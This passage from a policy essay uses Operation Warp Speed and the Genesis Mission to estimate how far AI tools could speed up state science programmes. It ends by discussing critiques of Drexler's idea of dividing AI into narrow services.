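A vaccine against a new virus does better on those three questions than most civilian goals. A trial shows whether it protects people, almost every government wanted one in 2020, and scientists already knew several ways to make vaccines. Operation Warp Speed was the United States' programme to develop, manufacture and distribute Covid-19 vaccines within months. The review article *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* calls it a "Manhattan Project Style project". The programme's steps have precise dates, so it is a good case for finding out how much of a crash programme's time goes on thinking, which AI tools might speed up, and how much on making and testing things.

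### From the virus's sequence to a vaccine

Moderna, an American company, makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. The recipient's cells use these instructions to make the spike protein on the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Designing such a vaccine mostly means choosing the right genetic sequence. The early dates below come from a Moderna press release, the start date of the final trial from the review *SARS-CoV-2*, and the authorisation date from GAO.

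| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the vaccine's sequence | 11–13 January | 2 | Design |
| Make the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | Manufacture |
| Test the batch and ship it | 7–24 February | 17 | Manufacture |
| Prepare to inject the first volunteer | 24 February–16 March | 21 | Trials |
| Early trials, until the final one began | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Trials |
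| Final trial and regulator's review | 27 July–18 December | 144 | Trials |

Moderna's vaccine took 342 days, of which design took two (about 0.6%) and trials and their preparation took 298 (87%). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised another mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, a week before Moderna's. Vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, and these two went through the same steps.

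The two days are a little misleading, because much of the thinking had happened before January 2020. The vaccine was the tenth infectious-disease vaccine that Moderna had taken into trials, and more than 1,400 people had already volunteered for the earlier trials. The Pentagon's research agency awarded the company up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Counting from 2013, design and research would take up a far larger share of the time.

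Most of the time saved in 2020 came from overlapping the steps. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that every company that had begun its final trial by January 2021 did so before its first trial had finished. At least half of the companies started injecting people before completing certain animal studies. They relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type or ran the studies alongside the trials. One company said it reviewed the results of its second trial in three weeks, instead of the usual six months, before starting the third. Another skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed.

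The companies still had to gather some evidence in sequence. Moderna (2020) listed what it needed before its final trial could begin, including results after the second dose in the first trial, a safety report from the second trial, and animal tests showing that the vaccine would not make the disease worse. In the final trial, volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA's decision drew on a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. The dosing interval and follow-up add up to about 88 days for a typical volunteer, and faster analysis would not shorten that.

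Part of this minimum depends on how much evidence regulators decide is enough. A full licence typically requires at least six months of follow-up, although most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. The FDA used a quicker emergency procedure, and a regulator willing to accept more risk could have moved faster.

### Who ran it and what it bought

The health and defence departments ran Operation Warp Speed together. The health department contributed its knowledge of vaccines, and the Defense Department contributed experienced contracting staff and the Army's engineers. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that the programme put a named leader in charge of each product, with authority to release money quickly, and that vaccine developers preferred this to the government's existing, fragmented arrangement. Defence officials told GAO that regular access to senior leaders cut months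 from the usual time for buying vaccines. They started with only 10 to 12 people directly supporting the programme, which was too few.

The programme started with about 100 possible vaccines, according to Michigan Public (2021), and backed six. It chose two from each of three platforms, which are general methods of delivering genetic instructions or proteins that can be used against many diseases. Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver genetic code for the spike protein. Novavax and Sanofi, which worked with GSK, injected the protein itself, the only one of the three methods with a record in licensed vaccines. The table, from GAO's audits, gives each company's first production deal, for 100 million doses.

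| Company | Platform | First production deal | US status in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus | $1 billion | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus | $1.2 billion | Not authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Not authorised |
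| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Not authorised |

The three platforms, like the Manhattan Project's parallel approaches, had different weaknesses. But all six vaccines trained the immune system on the same spike protein, so every candidate would have failed if antibodies against the spike had not protected people.

The programme also needed much less integration than Apollo. Each company made a complete vaccine, so a fault in Sanofi's did not affect Moderna's. The companies interfered with each other mainly by competing for supplies, so officials listed the materials that all six needed and put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, which obliged suppliers to fill those orders first. By the spring of 2021, the ratings were starting to make it harder for makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, to get supplies.

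The government ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna received $430 million for development and then a contract at $12.25 a dose, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The Defense Department paid Moderna as it met milestones, even before authorisation, so taxpayers would have borne much of the loss if the vaccine had failed. Companies could therefore start large-scale manufacture during the trials, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw work to expand their factories. Schriever had also overlapped production with testing in the missile programme, an approach he called concurrency.

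Pfizer's arrangement was different in that the government gave it no development money and agreed to pay $19.50 a dose on delivery, only after authorisation. This is close to an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if somebody succeeds in making it. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* applies the comparison to the programme's contracts in general, but it fits Pfizer's best. Pfizer also didn't let officials into its factories, as the other five companies did, and Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, later said he wished the company had been more open with the government.

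Pfizer finished first, so a large company with a guaranteed buyer evidently didn't need the state to manage its research. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Pfizer had the same priority ratings and cooperative regulator as the other companies. Moderna, a much smaller firm, might have struggled on its own to pay for a trial as large as Pfizer's.

### Late doses and unused candidates

The official goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The wording was ambiguous, and Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) treats it as a promise of all 300 million by January. Michigan Public reports that Pfizer and Moderna were contracted to deliver only 55 million doses by the end of 2020. By 30 December the programme had shipped about 12.4 million, less than a quarter of that.

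Slaoui blamed the ordinary difficulty of making vaccines, and said officials had set aggressive timelines knowing they might miss them. GAO's evidence mostly supports him. Staff at one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had arrived within a week. Too few plants could put vaccine into sterile vials, and the Defense Department lent quality-control staff to sites that couldn't recruit their own. Manufacturers released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February 2021, then 24 million a week until the end of March, when the total reached 226 million.

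Trials set the pace until December 2020, and manufacturing set it afterwards, even though the companies had started production early. Without that early start, the wait for doses would have been much longer.

By September 2021 the government had committed at least $29.8 billion, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). It had contracted to buy 1.7 billion doses, including 500 million of the three candidates that still lacked authorisation in January 2022. Not all three were scientific failures, since other countries were using AstraZeneca's vaccine widely and Novavax's won American authorisation later that year. Still, a state that buys products before they are proven to work should expect to pay for some it never uses.

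GAO also examined the programme's master schedule in June 2021 and found that it had no valid critical path. About 41% of the unfinished activities were missing a link to an activity they depended on or to one that depended on them. According to the schedule, one final trial could start 667 days late without delaying the vaccine. Officials replied that they had never meant the schedule to be complete, and that it helped the organisations agree on dates. Like Polaris, the programme reached its main goal without relying on an accurate chart of its schedule.

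### A formula for partial speed-up

If AI tools speed up only the thinking, the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose a programme takes time *T*, a fraction *p* of its critical path is thinking, and tools make that thinking *s* times faster. The new duration is

*T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, and the same calculation applies to a crash programme. If thinking takes up 40% of the critical path of a 36-month programme, tools that make it 100 times faster would cut the total to 36 × (0.6 + 0.004), or about 21.7 months. Infinitely fast tools would cut it to 21.6 months. Almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold speedup, which would shorten the programme to about 23 months.

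| Share of thinking (*p*) | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2 months | 32.8 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| 40% | 28.8 months | 23.0 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| 80% | 21.6 months | 10.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The 40% is an assumption, and the answer depends more on it than on how capable the tools are. A historian could estimate the share for a real programme by reconstructing the critical path from dated records. They would then ask, for each stretch, whether everyone was waiting for a person to work something out, or for concrete to set, a machine to arrive or a volunteer's immune system to respond. The thinking share is the time spent on the first kind of waiting divided by the total.

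The formula can overestimate the speed-up, because shortening one chain of tasks can leave another as the longest, as in the PERT example. It can also underestimate the speed-up when better thinking removes physical work, for example by preventing a failed test.

### Rough estimates for the three programmes

For Moderna's vaccine, thinking 100 times faster would have saved about two of the 342 days. If a three-week review of trial data also counts as thinking, the saving rises to about 23 days.

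The Manhattan Project took 42 months from approval in January 1942 to the first test in July 1945. Its leaders spent roughly the first 11 comparing routes, until Groves told DuPont to begin the plutonium works. Scientists were also running experiments in those months, and DuPont's engineers went on designing after construction began, so 11 months is only a rough measure of the time spent thinking. Los Alamos worked on implosion almost until the test, but even a perfect design in 1944 would have had to wait for plutonium, because the first Hanford reactor reached full power only in February 1945.

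Apollo is harder to divide into phases. The landing came 98 months after Kennedy's speech. NASA spent about the first 14 months choosing a route to the Moon, and the last 20 came after the first Saturn V flight. Design, construction and ground testing overlapped during the 64 months in between, so nobody can separate them using the dates alone.

| Programme | Actual time | Time counted as thinking | New time if thinking is 100 times faster |
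|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's vaccine | 342 days | 2 days | 340 days |
| Manhattan Project | 42 months | 11 months | 31 months |
| Apollo, lowest estimate | 98 months | 14 months | 84 months |
| Apollo, highest estimate | 98 months | 78 months | 21 months |

The highest estimate for Apollo is absurd because it counts building the rockets as thinking, but even that estimate leaves 20 months of flights. The range is too wide for a government to learn much about what superhuman design tools would have done for Apollo. Better records of what each team was waiting for would narrow it.

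### Whether better tools would shrink the rest

All of these estimates assume that the speed of the physical work is fixed, which people who expect rapid progress from AI would dispute. If tools also made the physical work *r* times faster, the duration would be *T* × [(1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*]. In the 36-month example, doubling the speed of the physical work cuts the duration from 21.7 months to 10.9, which saves far more time than any further gain in thinking speed could.

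Simulation is one way to do it. Wheeler had suspected that something like the xenon problem could arise at Hanford, and a tool that calculated its size in 1943 might have saved the months workers spent connecting extra tubes. A good model of Y-12 might have revealed that its magnets would pull the tanks out of line. But people can simulate only the hazards they think of, and NASA lost three astronauts to one that nobody had thought to test for. Superhuman tools might be better at identifying such hazards, though a narrow tool for electrical design would not necessarily check the cabin's fabrics.

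Better designs would also save time by reducing failed tests, and they would save more where tests fail more often. In the earlier all-up testing example, perfect design would save only 0.3 of a launch on average if each stage had a 10% chance of a fault, but three launches if every stage was sure to fail the first time. Atlas and the N1 were closer to the second case. A better design could hardly have shortened Moderna's final trial, because the vaccine proved about 95% effective at the first attempt. Sanofi might have gained more, because the results of its early trial delayed large-scale manufacture.

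*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but thinks hardly anyone has worked out whether the technologies would follow so soon. It proposes taking one technology, specifying what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take.

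Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that robots could build and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI knows of no other public example of this kind. If Binder is right, construction need not be slow, but he assumes abundant robot labour, which a state with a portfolio of design tools would not automatically have. Faster construction would also help less if suppliers had not automated too. Warp Speed's factories had to wait for reagents and vials from other companies, and a fire at one supplier and an explosion at another disrupted the supply of a raw material they needed.

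Cotra's prediction is also about general agents that could manage a whole supply chain. Narrow tools would need people to manage it, so the prediction is weak evidence about what a portfolio of such tools could achieve.

Epoch AI defends this kind of forecasting by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. His example shows that good theory can identify a workable technology long before anyone builds it, and that building it can take decades.

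The most developed plan for making vaccines faster relies on doing the work in advance. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which paid for Moderna's first trial batch, wants vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, a 2025 account of its plans, argues that this is possible only if developers have already improved their platforms and gained manufacturing experience between outbreaks. AI tools could do a good deal of that preparation, but they would not change the 88 days that a typical volunteer spent between the first dose and the end of follow-up. Keeping the 2020 standard of evidence would leave only 12 of the 100 days for design, manufacture, earlier trials and the regulator's decision, so the schedule would have to rely on less follow-up or on evidence from earlier vaccines.

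## The Genesis Mission: a present-day state portfolio of AI tools

The plan for 100-day vaccines depends on building platforms before anyone knows which virus they will be used against. The US government is trying something similar for science in general. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which aims to give researchers shared AI tools, data and computing power. According to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026), both Trump and Darío Gil, who runs the mission, call it the administration's "Manhattan or Apollo project". The mission is only a year old, so there is evidence of how the government has organised it but little evidence of what it will achieve.

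### The order and its aim

The executive order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission and setting priorities for the Energy Department's resources, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies, according to *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the House Republican Policy Committee's summary for members of Congress. Gil, who spent 22 years at IBM and became its worldwide head of research, directs the mission as the department's under secretary for science. He oversees 17 national laboratories and 40,000 scientists. Several of the laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as Manhattan Project sites.

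The department's launch statement, published by NETL as *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, promises to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* sets a five-year target for the national laboratories. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, and doubling in five means about 15%.

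This goal has a number and a date, but whether productivity has doubled could depend on whether people count papers, patents, working devices or economic returns, and "impact" is vaguer still. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the department offer quantifiable outcomes and that Congress insist on clear, concrete goals before supporting the mission.

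### What the government is putting together

The centre of the programme is the American Science and Security Platform, which *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes as a system connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Slides from the DOE Office of Science (2026) list three new supercomputers that the department is acquiring, two in partnership with Oracle and Nvidia and one with AMD. Research teams that win awards can use these computing resources, AI models from industry, and software for building agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves).

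The Genesis Mission includes both narrow and general AI tools. At a conference in Chicago, a Google representative offered the laboratories AlphaFold, a narrow tool. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) also lists OpenAI and Anthropic, best known for general language models, among the partners. Gil wants agents to propose hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. If Genesis succeeds, it will therefore be weak evidence that narrow tools could have done the same work without general ones.

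The department has also changed its vocabulary. It referred to AI in its July announcement of awards but mostly to "Super Intelligence" in its October one, even for software that designs microchips. This use of the term is much looser than usual.

Data seems to be the hardest part to integrate so far. Gil told FedScoop, in an interview for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that making old datasets usable by AI still takes a huge amount of effort and that publishing them on a website is not enough. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets and set common standards across the laboratories. Without them, if one laboratory records temperatures before correcting for a faulty sensor and another records them afterwards, a model trained on both will learn the error as if it were a real physical effect. Many scientific instruments also need upgrading,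 and Gil said that this work is unfinished.

### The first year in figures

In February 2026 the Energy Department published 26 national challenges on subjects including nuclear power, manufacturing, buildings and critical minerals, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). In March the department offered $293 million for teams to work on them. It received more than 5,000 proposals. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that this was about two and a half times as many as the department's next largest call had attracted.

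The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 Phase I awards made in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. In all, 342 institutions took part. In October the department added six more Phase I projects and 12 larger Phase II projects. It counts 297 projects in total, one more than the sum of these figures. Roughly one proposal in 17 won funding.

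The awards are small by the standards of the earlier megaprojects. The American Institute of Physics reports that Gil announced over $250 million from the department's budget for research awards at a summit in July. The average is about $0.9 million across 278 projects, though the largest, on nuclear energy, is to receive $60 million over three years. The 12 Phase II projects share $159 million, or about $13 million each. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department had also announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects in December 2025, most of it for national laboratories.

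FedScoop reports that by November 2026, across the whole mission, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other contributions. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) lists NASA and the health and defence departments among the agencies.

These commitments are not all new cash for one programme. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of language models. Google sets the price of its own tokens, so the gift may cost it much less than $40 million. The agencies' figure may also include research they would have funded anyway.

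Gil says the United States spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development. The federal commitment of $5 billion is about 0.5% of one year's spending, or 0.75% with industry's share included. The government is therefore counting on fairly cheap tools to change how researchers use a much larger sum. That could happen, since useful software costs little to copy, but the plan is very different from Apollo, which paid directly for nearly all the work needed to reach its goal.

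### Two projects and who joins the results

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes each Phase II project in a sentence that gives the AI's job and the lead institution but includes little about what people will do.

One project will build a digital twin of SPARC, a device for demonstrating fusion power. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms in an extremely hot gas. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep matched to a real machine, and this one will use AI to simulate SPARC and look for better ways to run it. People presumably decide which of its suggestions to try, and they have to build and maintain the machine. Combining the result with the rest of the work should be fairly simple, because Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads the project and is also building SPARC. But if the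 model omits something that matters only at full power, as the calculations for Hanford omitted xenon, engineers may not find out until they run the device.

Another project, MOAT-Core, will develop a shared platform to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously. Accelerators push beams of particles to very high speeds for experiments. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California leads the project, but the accelerators are at several laboratories. Software would make some of the decisions about running the machines, while people would still choose the experiments and repair the equipment.

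Integration is harder here because accelerators differ in their magnets, sensors and controls. Staff at each laboratory will probably have to connect the common platform to their own machine, and leading the project doesn't give Berkeley authority over another laboratory's accelerator. That lack of authority may not matter much if the teams can agree on a simple interface, like the one NASA used between the Saturn V and the spacecraft. Otherwise Berkeley could end up somewhat like ELDO's Secretariat, which was responsible for a European rocket but could not control its parts.

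The fusion project and the accelerator project do not depend on each other, so MOAT-Core can continue if the digital twin fails. Each team integrates its own work, and the department supplies tools and computing to all of them. This limits the damage from any one failure, but it also means the department is not learning how to combine many AI tools into one larger system.

### How much the tools could speed up

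Other Phase II projects also depend on physical work. The last column of this table is inferred from the department's short descriptions.

| Lead institution | What the project will do | Physical work it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| University of California San Diego | Expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models for engineering crops and microbes | Measuring RNA, then growing the crops and microbes |
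| University of California Irvine | Map and manage underground reservoirs of geothermal energy | Drilling and monitoring wells |
| University of Washington | Predict and design enzymes | Making the enzymes and testing them |
| Fermilab | Design microchips for space, high radiation and extreme cold | Manufacturing and testing the chips |
| MIT | Speed up supercomputer calculations in particle physics | Little beyond running the computers |

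The MIT project could gain the most from faster calculation, because its product is a calculation. The geothermal project might gain much less, because it still requires drilling.

According to Broadband Breakfast, Gil expects AI to make research a hundred times faster. If 1% of a project's critical path stays at its old speed, the project can't go more than 100 times faster, even if everything else takes no time. Doubling the speed is much more plausible. If AI makes thinking 100 times faster and changes nothing else, a project takes half as long when thinking makes up about 50.5% of its critical path. Thinking may be a smaller share of many projects, particularly those with long trials or large construction works. Productivity could also double in other ways, for instance if better predictions prevented failed experiments.

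The government is also trying to speed up laboratory work. The Potomac Officers Club, a trade site for government contractors, reports that in June the Energy Department and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion research partnership. Its first project is to develop laboratory systems that use AI and robots. If such systems work reliably, they could save far more time than faster models could.

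### No single destination

Genesis differs most clearly from Apollo in having no event that would mark its success. In November 2026 Gil appeared with the directors of Fermilab and Argonne National Laboratory at an event during a supercomputing conference. MeriTalk, which helped to organise the event and reported on it enthusiastically, says that all three declined to define success by a single moonshot outcome. Norbert Holtkamp, Fermilab's director, did name making quantum computing work as one ambition for the laboratories to share.

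Gil defends the mission as a way to supply shared capabilities to many fields, some of which will move faster than others. He wants scientists to have enough computing power that only their imagination and ability limit them, and each institution to feel that it is shaping the work. EFE's *EEUU anuncia 293 millones de dólares para acelerar la innovación científica* reports that when he called the mission an "Apollo moment" at an Nvidia conference in March, he was talking about a transformation in how people do research. In his blog post *Genesis*, the Spanish commentator Dans (2026) similarly writes that the Manhattan Project produced one specific technology, whereas Genesis is supposed to produce a machine for making discoveries.

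A portfolio of tools is a reasonable way to support science when nobody knows where the next advance will come from. It resembles Richard Nelson's advice to strengthen a whole network of researchers and firms. Moderna's fast vaccine owed a good deal to years of earlier research that was not aimed at any particular pandemic. A single goal would also have forced the department to choose among fields such as fusion and medicine, and it might have lost some of its 15 partner agencies.

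The design makes failure hard to recognise, however. If each of the 297 projects had a 5% chance of a striking result without Genesis, about 15 would succeed anyway, and the department could fill an impressive report with them. A better test would compare the funded projects with rejected proposals that reviewers had ranked almost as high. With more than 4,700 rejections, the department should have plenty of candidates, although some of those teams will have found money elsewhere.

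Individual parts of the mission could still have testable goals. In September 2026 the department launched a competition to speed up development of a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that keeps working despite errors in its components. The aim, according to a Fast Company headline on the department's page, is to make quantum computers "scientifically useful by 2028". People could check whether the department met this goal once it specified what counts as useful. The nuclear project could likewise be judged on construction times and operating costs.

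Genesis also gives its director less control than Groves or Phillips had. Gil runs the laboratories and the department's awards, while NASA and the Defense Department control their own contributions. MeriTalk reports that teams usually keep ownership of what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. This probably attracts companies, but if the government later wanted to combine a dozen of these inventions in one system, it would have no obvious way to make the teams redesign them to fit together.

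### The dispute over money

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027, to come from unspent infrastructure funds, for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee Genesis. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) lists this request alongside proposed cuts to existing research and the House Appropriations Committee's recommendations. The table gives figures in millions of dollars.

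| | 2026 funding | White House request for 2027 | House committee for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,250 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| Its biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | 800 |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | New office | 1,200 | 0 |

The request would have given the offices under Gil a total of $8.38 billion, an increase of only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Excluding the new office, that total would have fallen by about $1.1 billion.

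Critics worry that Genesis is taking money from the research it depends on. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds. In its budget request, the department justified a proposed cut to biological and environmental research by writing that it "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". The request shows that the administration wanted to shift spending toward Genesis, but not whether officials have moved money that Congress had already approved for something else.

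In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, supports the Genesis awards but objects that the same budget would cut the National Science Foundation by 55%. He points out that the foundation spent decades funding research that helped to produce modern AI. The foundation replied that its work and the Energy Department's are complementary. That is true, but both need money. AI tools for science are trained on measurements from earlier research, so a state that cut funding for measurements to buy the tools would eventually run short of data to train them.

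Congress has so far protected much of the older research and been cautious about the new office. The House committee supports the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail about its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In November the Senate's appropriations committee published a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. That is 39% of the $1.2 billion request, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same activities.

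Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. A temporary measure kept the department at its 2026 funding level until 11 December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing another extension of about three months, which would postpone the decision until the spring. Gil has described Genesis as a decade-long effort that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own, and he wants a bipartisan law to put it on a permanent footing. Kennedy's Moon programme also depended on Congress, but its managers could give a date and a destination when they asked for money.

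### Comparisons with China

Gil often presents Genesis as part of a race with China. At an event in April, he said that time was the only thing the United States could not waste, and that the country's shortage of AI supercomputers for government research was a particular concern.

Dans cites an analysis in Nature which found that Chinese publications on AI rose from 60,100 in 2015 to 273,900 in 2024, or 28.7% of the world total. He also cites a finding by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, that the Chinese government explicitly funds the use of AI in science. Neither finding establishes that China has an equivalent of Genesis, with one director and a shared platform. The papers could come from thousands of laboratories that barely coordinate with each other.

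## What the cases share, and whether narrow AI tools would combine in the same way

The Genesis Mission is too young to judge, but the older programmes provide plenty to compare it with.

| Programme | Testable goal | Integrator with authority | Parallel approaches | Tests of the whole | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | Groves, with Oppenheimer at Los Alamos | Several uranium methods, plus plutonium | One, in July 1945 | Succeeded in 42 months |
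| Atlas | A working long-range missile | Schriever, advised by Ramo-Wooldridge | Second contractors and the Titan missile | Many flights, with many early failures | Succeeded, well over budget |
| Polaris | A missile that a submerged submarine can fire | Raborn's office | Few | Test launches | Delivered in July 1960 |
| Apollo | A landing and safe return by the end of the decade | Mueller and Phillips | Three routes compared, then one chosen | Ground firings and flights without crews | Six landings, after a fatal fire |
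| N1 | A rocket that reaches orbit | Korolev, who could not command the best engine designer | Rival programmes that nobody combined | No ground firing of the whole first stage | Four launches, four failures |
| Europa | A satellite in orbit | None, only a weak Secretariat | None | Launches | Never reached orbit |
| California studies | None | None | None | None | No recommended programme carried out by 1969 |
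| War on cancer | A cure by 1976 | The National Cancer Institute, in part | Many lines of research | No single system to test | Missed the date, though death rates fell later |
| Operation Warp Speed | A vaccine that passes its trial | A named leader for each product | Six vaccines on three platforms | A final trial of each vaccine | Three authorised by February 2021 |
| Genesis Mission | None for the whole | Gil, within his own department | 297 projects with different aims | None so far | Too early to tell |

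The five clear successes (the Manhattan Project, Atlas, Polaris, Apollo and Warp Speed) all had a checkable goal, someone with authority over the parts that had to fit together, and tests of the finished product. The N1 and Europa had checkable goals but nobody with enough authority. Trying several approaches in parallel is less clearly linked to success, since Polaris mostly followed one design. These features also tended to occur together, so we can't tell from ten well-known programmes which mattered most.

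### The specialists were people

In the finished programmes, people did all the work that the argument would give to AI tools. The main objection to the argument is that these people had narrow jobs but general intelligence, which let them do useful things that nobody had assigned to them.

The specialists in these projects could also work outside their specialties. Segrè went to Oak Ridge about faulty measurements and noticed a safety hazard, which a tool built only to correct measurements would have missed. The Oak Ridge engineers could redesign the plant once Feynman had explained physics from outside their field, and scientists at Los Alamos moved from the gun design to implosion within weeks. The people who integrated the specialists' work were generalists too. Groves was not a physicist, but he knew when to distrust an expert's estimate and whom to send to check it.

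This objection challenges premise 3, that AI tools can fill the specialists' roles. It also weakens premise 2, that an organisation can integrate the results, because the specialists did some of the integrating themselves. Apollo's engineers, for example, rejected many proposed design changes before these reached Low's board.

The objection can be overstated, because much of the work, such as cubing numbers at Los Alamos, did not need general intelligence, and computers have since taken over that kind of arithmetic. General intelligence was decisive at only a few moments, but some of those moments determined whether a factory worked, and nobody could have predicted who would need it. A state with a portfolio of narrow AI tools would still employ people, but it would have to find out whether a few people at the centre could notice what thousands spread through the work used to notice by accident.

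### Whether intelligence divides into services

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, made a more general version of the objection in 2022. He expects that splitting advanced AI into separate services will either lose whatever makes intelligence powerful, leaving the services too weak to matter, or leave one of them general enough to raise the whole problem of alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend). He thinks Drexler's scheme tries to avoid that problem by having people and narrow services do the decisive work together.

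AlphaFold seems to fall between these two results. It is very useful to biologists, and nobody worries about its intentions. But it solves a problem that biologists had already defined, and it was trained on protein structures they had spent decades measuring. Soares is more concerned with work that requires new understanding. A tool trained to help with the cancer research of 1971, for example, might only have sped up the search for cancer viruses. His objection is therefore fairly weak for goals like Apollo's, where people already knew the basic science, and much stronger for goals like curing cancer.

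Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts more of Drexler's picture. He expects AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he sees a trade-off, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

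He argues in part that many tasks do not separate cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations, essays and a lot of background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

Ngo accepts that a general AI system might have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, each part's job. Systems that learn their own internal structure were already beating systems structured by engineers, and he thinks this is because people are not clever enough to know the best structure. Drexler can't easily drop the requirement, because if any component that does useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of a human brain, and calling the brain a collection of services does nothing to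 make it safe.

He also predicts that services will merge because many of them need the same abilities. Language models are evidence for this, since companies now sell one model for jobs that used to need separate programs. Finally, he objects directly to premise 2. He thinks that combining services to do unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, so the overseer might be the dangerous general system that the scheme was supposed to avoid.

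Apollo gives some reason to doubt that understandable parts are always a handicap, because NASA saved a great deal of work by keeping the connection between the Saturn V and the spacecraft simple. But a rocket and a spacecraft are physical objects with an obvious place to divide them, and NASA did not have the option of a design that had learned its own structure. Ngo's best example is understanding an idea, which has no such obvious division, so his objection probably applies more to planning and strategy than to designing machines.

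Common sense is another ability that is hard to divide. In his *Book Review* of Drexler's 2019 report, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. There are few past cases to train a tool on, so people rely on a general sense of how the world works, drawn from thousands of subjects. Alexander reports Drexler's answer that such reasoning would still be a service, though it might need a new type of AI with a fairly complete model of the world. The word "service" would then describe only how people use the system, not how narrow it is.

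### Hanson's comparison with firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson defends Drexler against such critics. He points out that both sides agree the interfaces between services are easier to inspect than what happens inside them. They disagree about whether doing many tasks in one system is so much more efficient that AI will come in large lumps.

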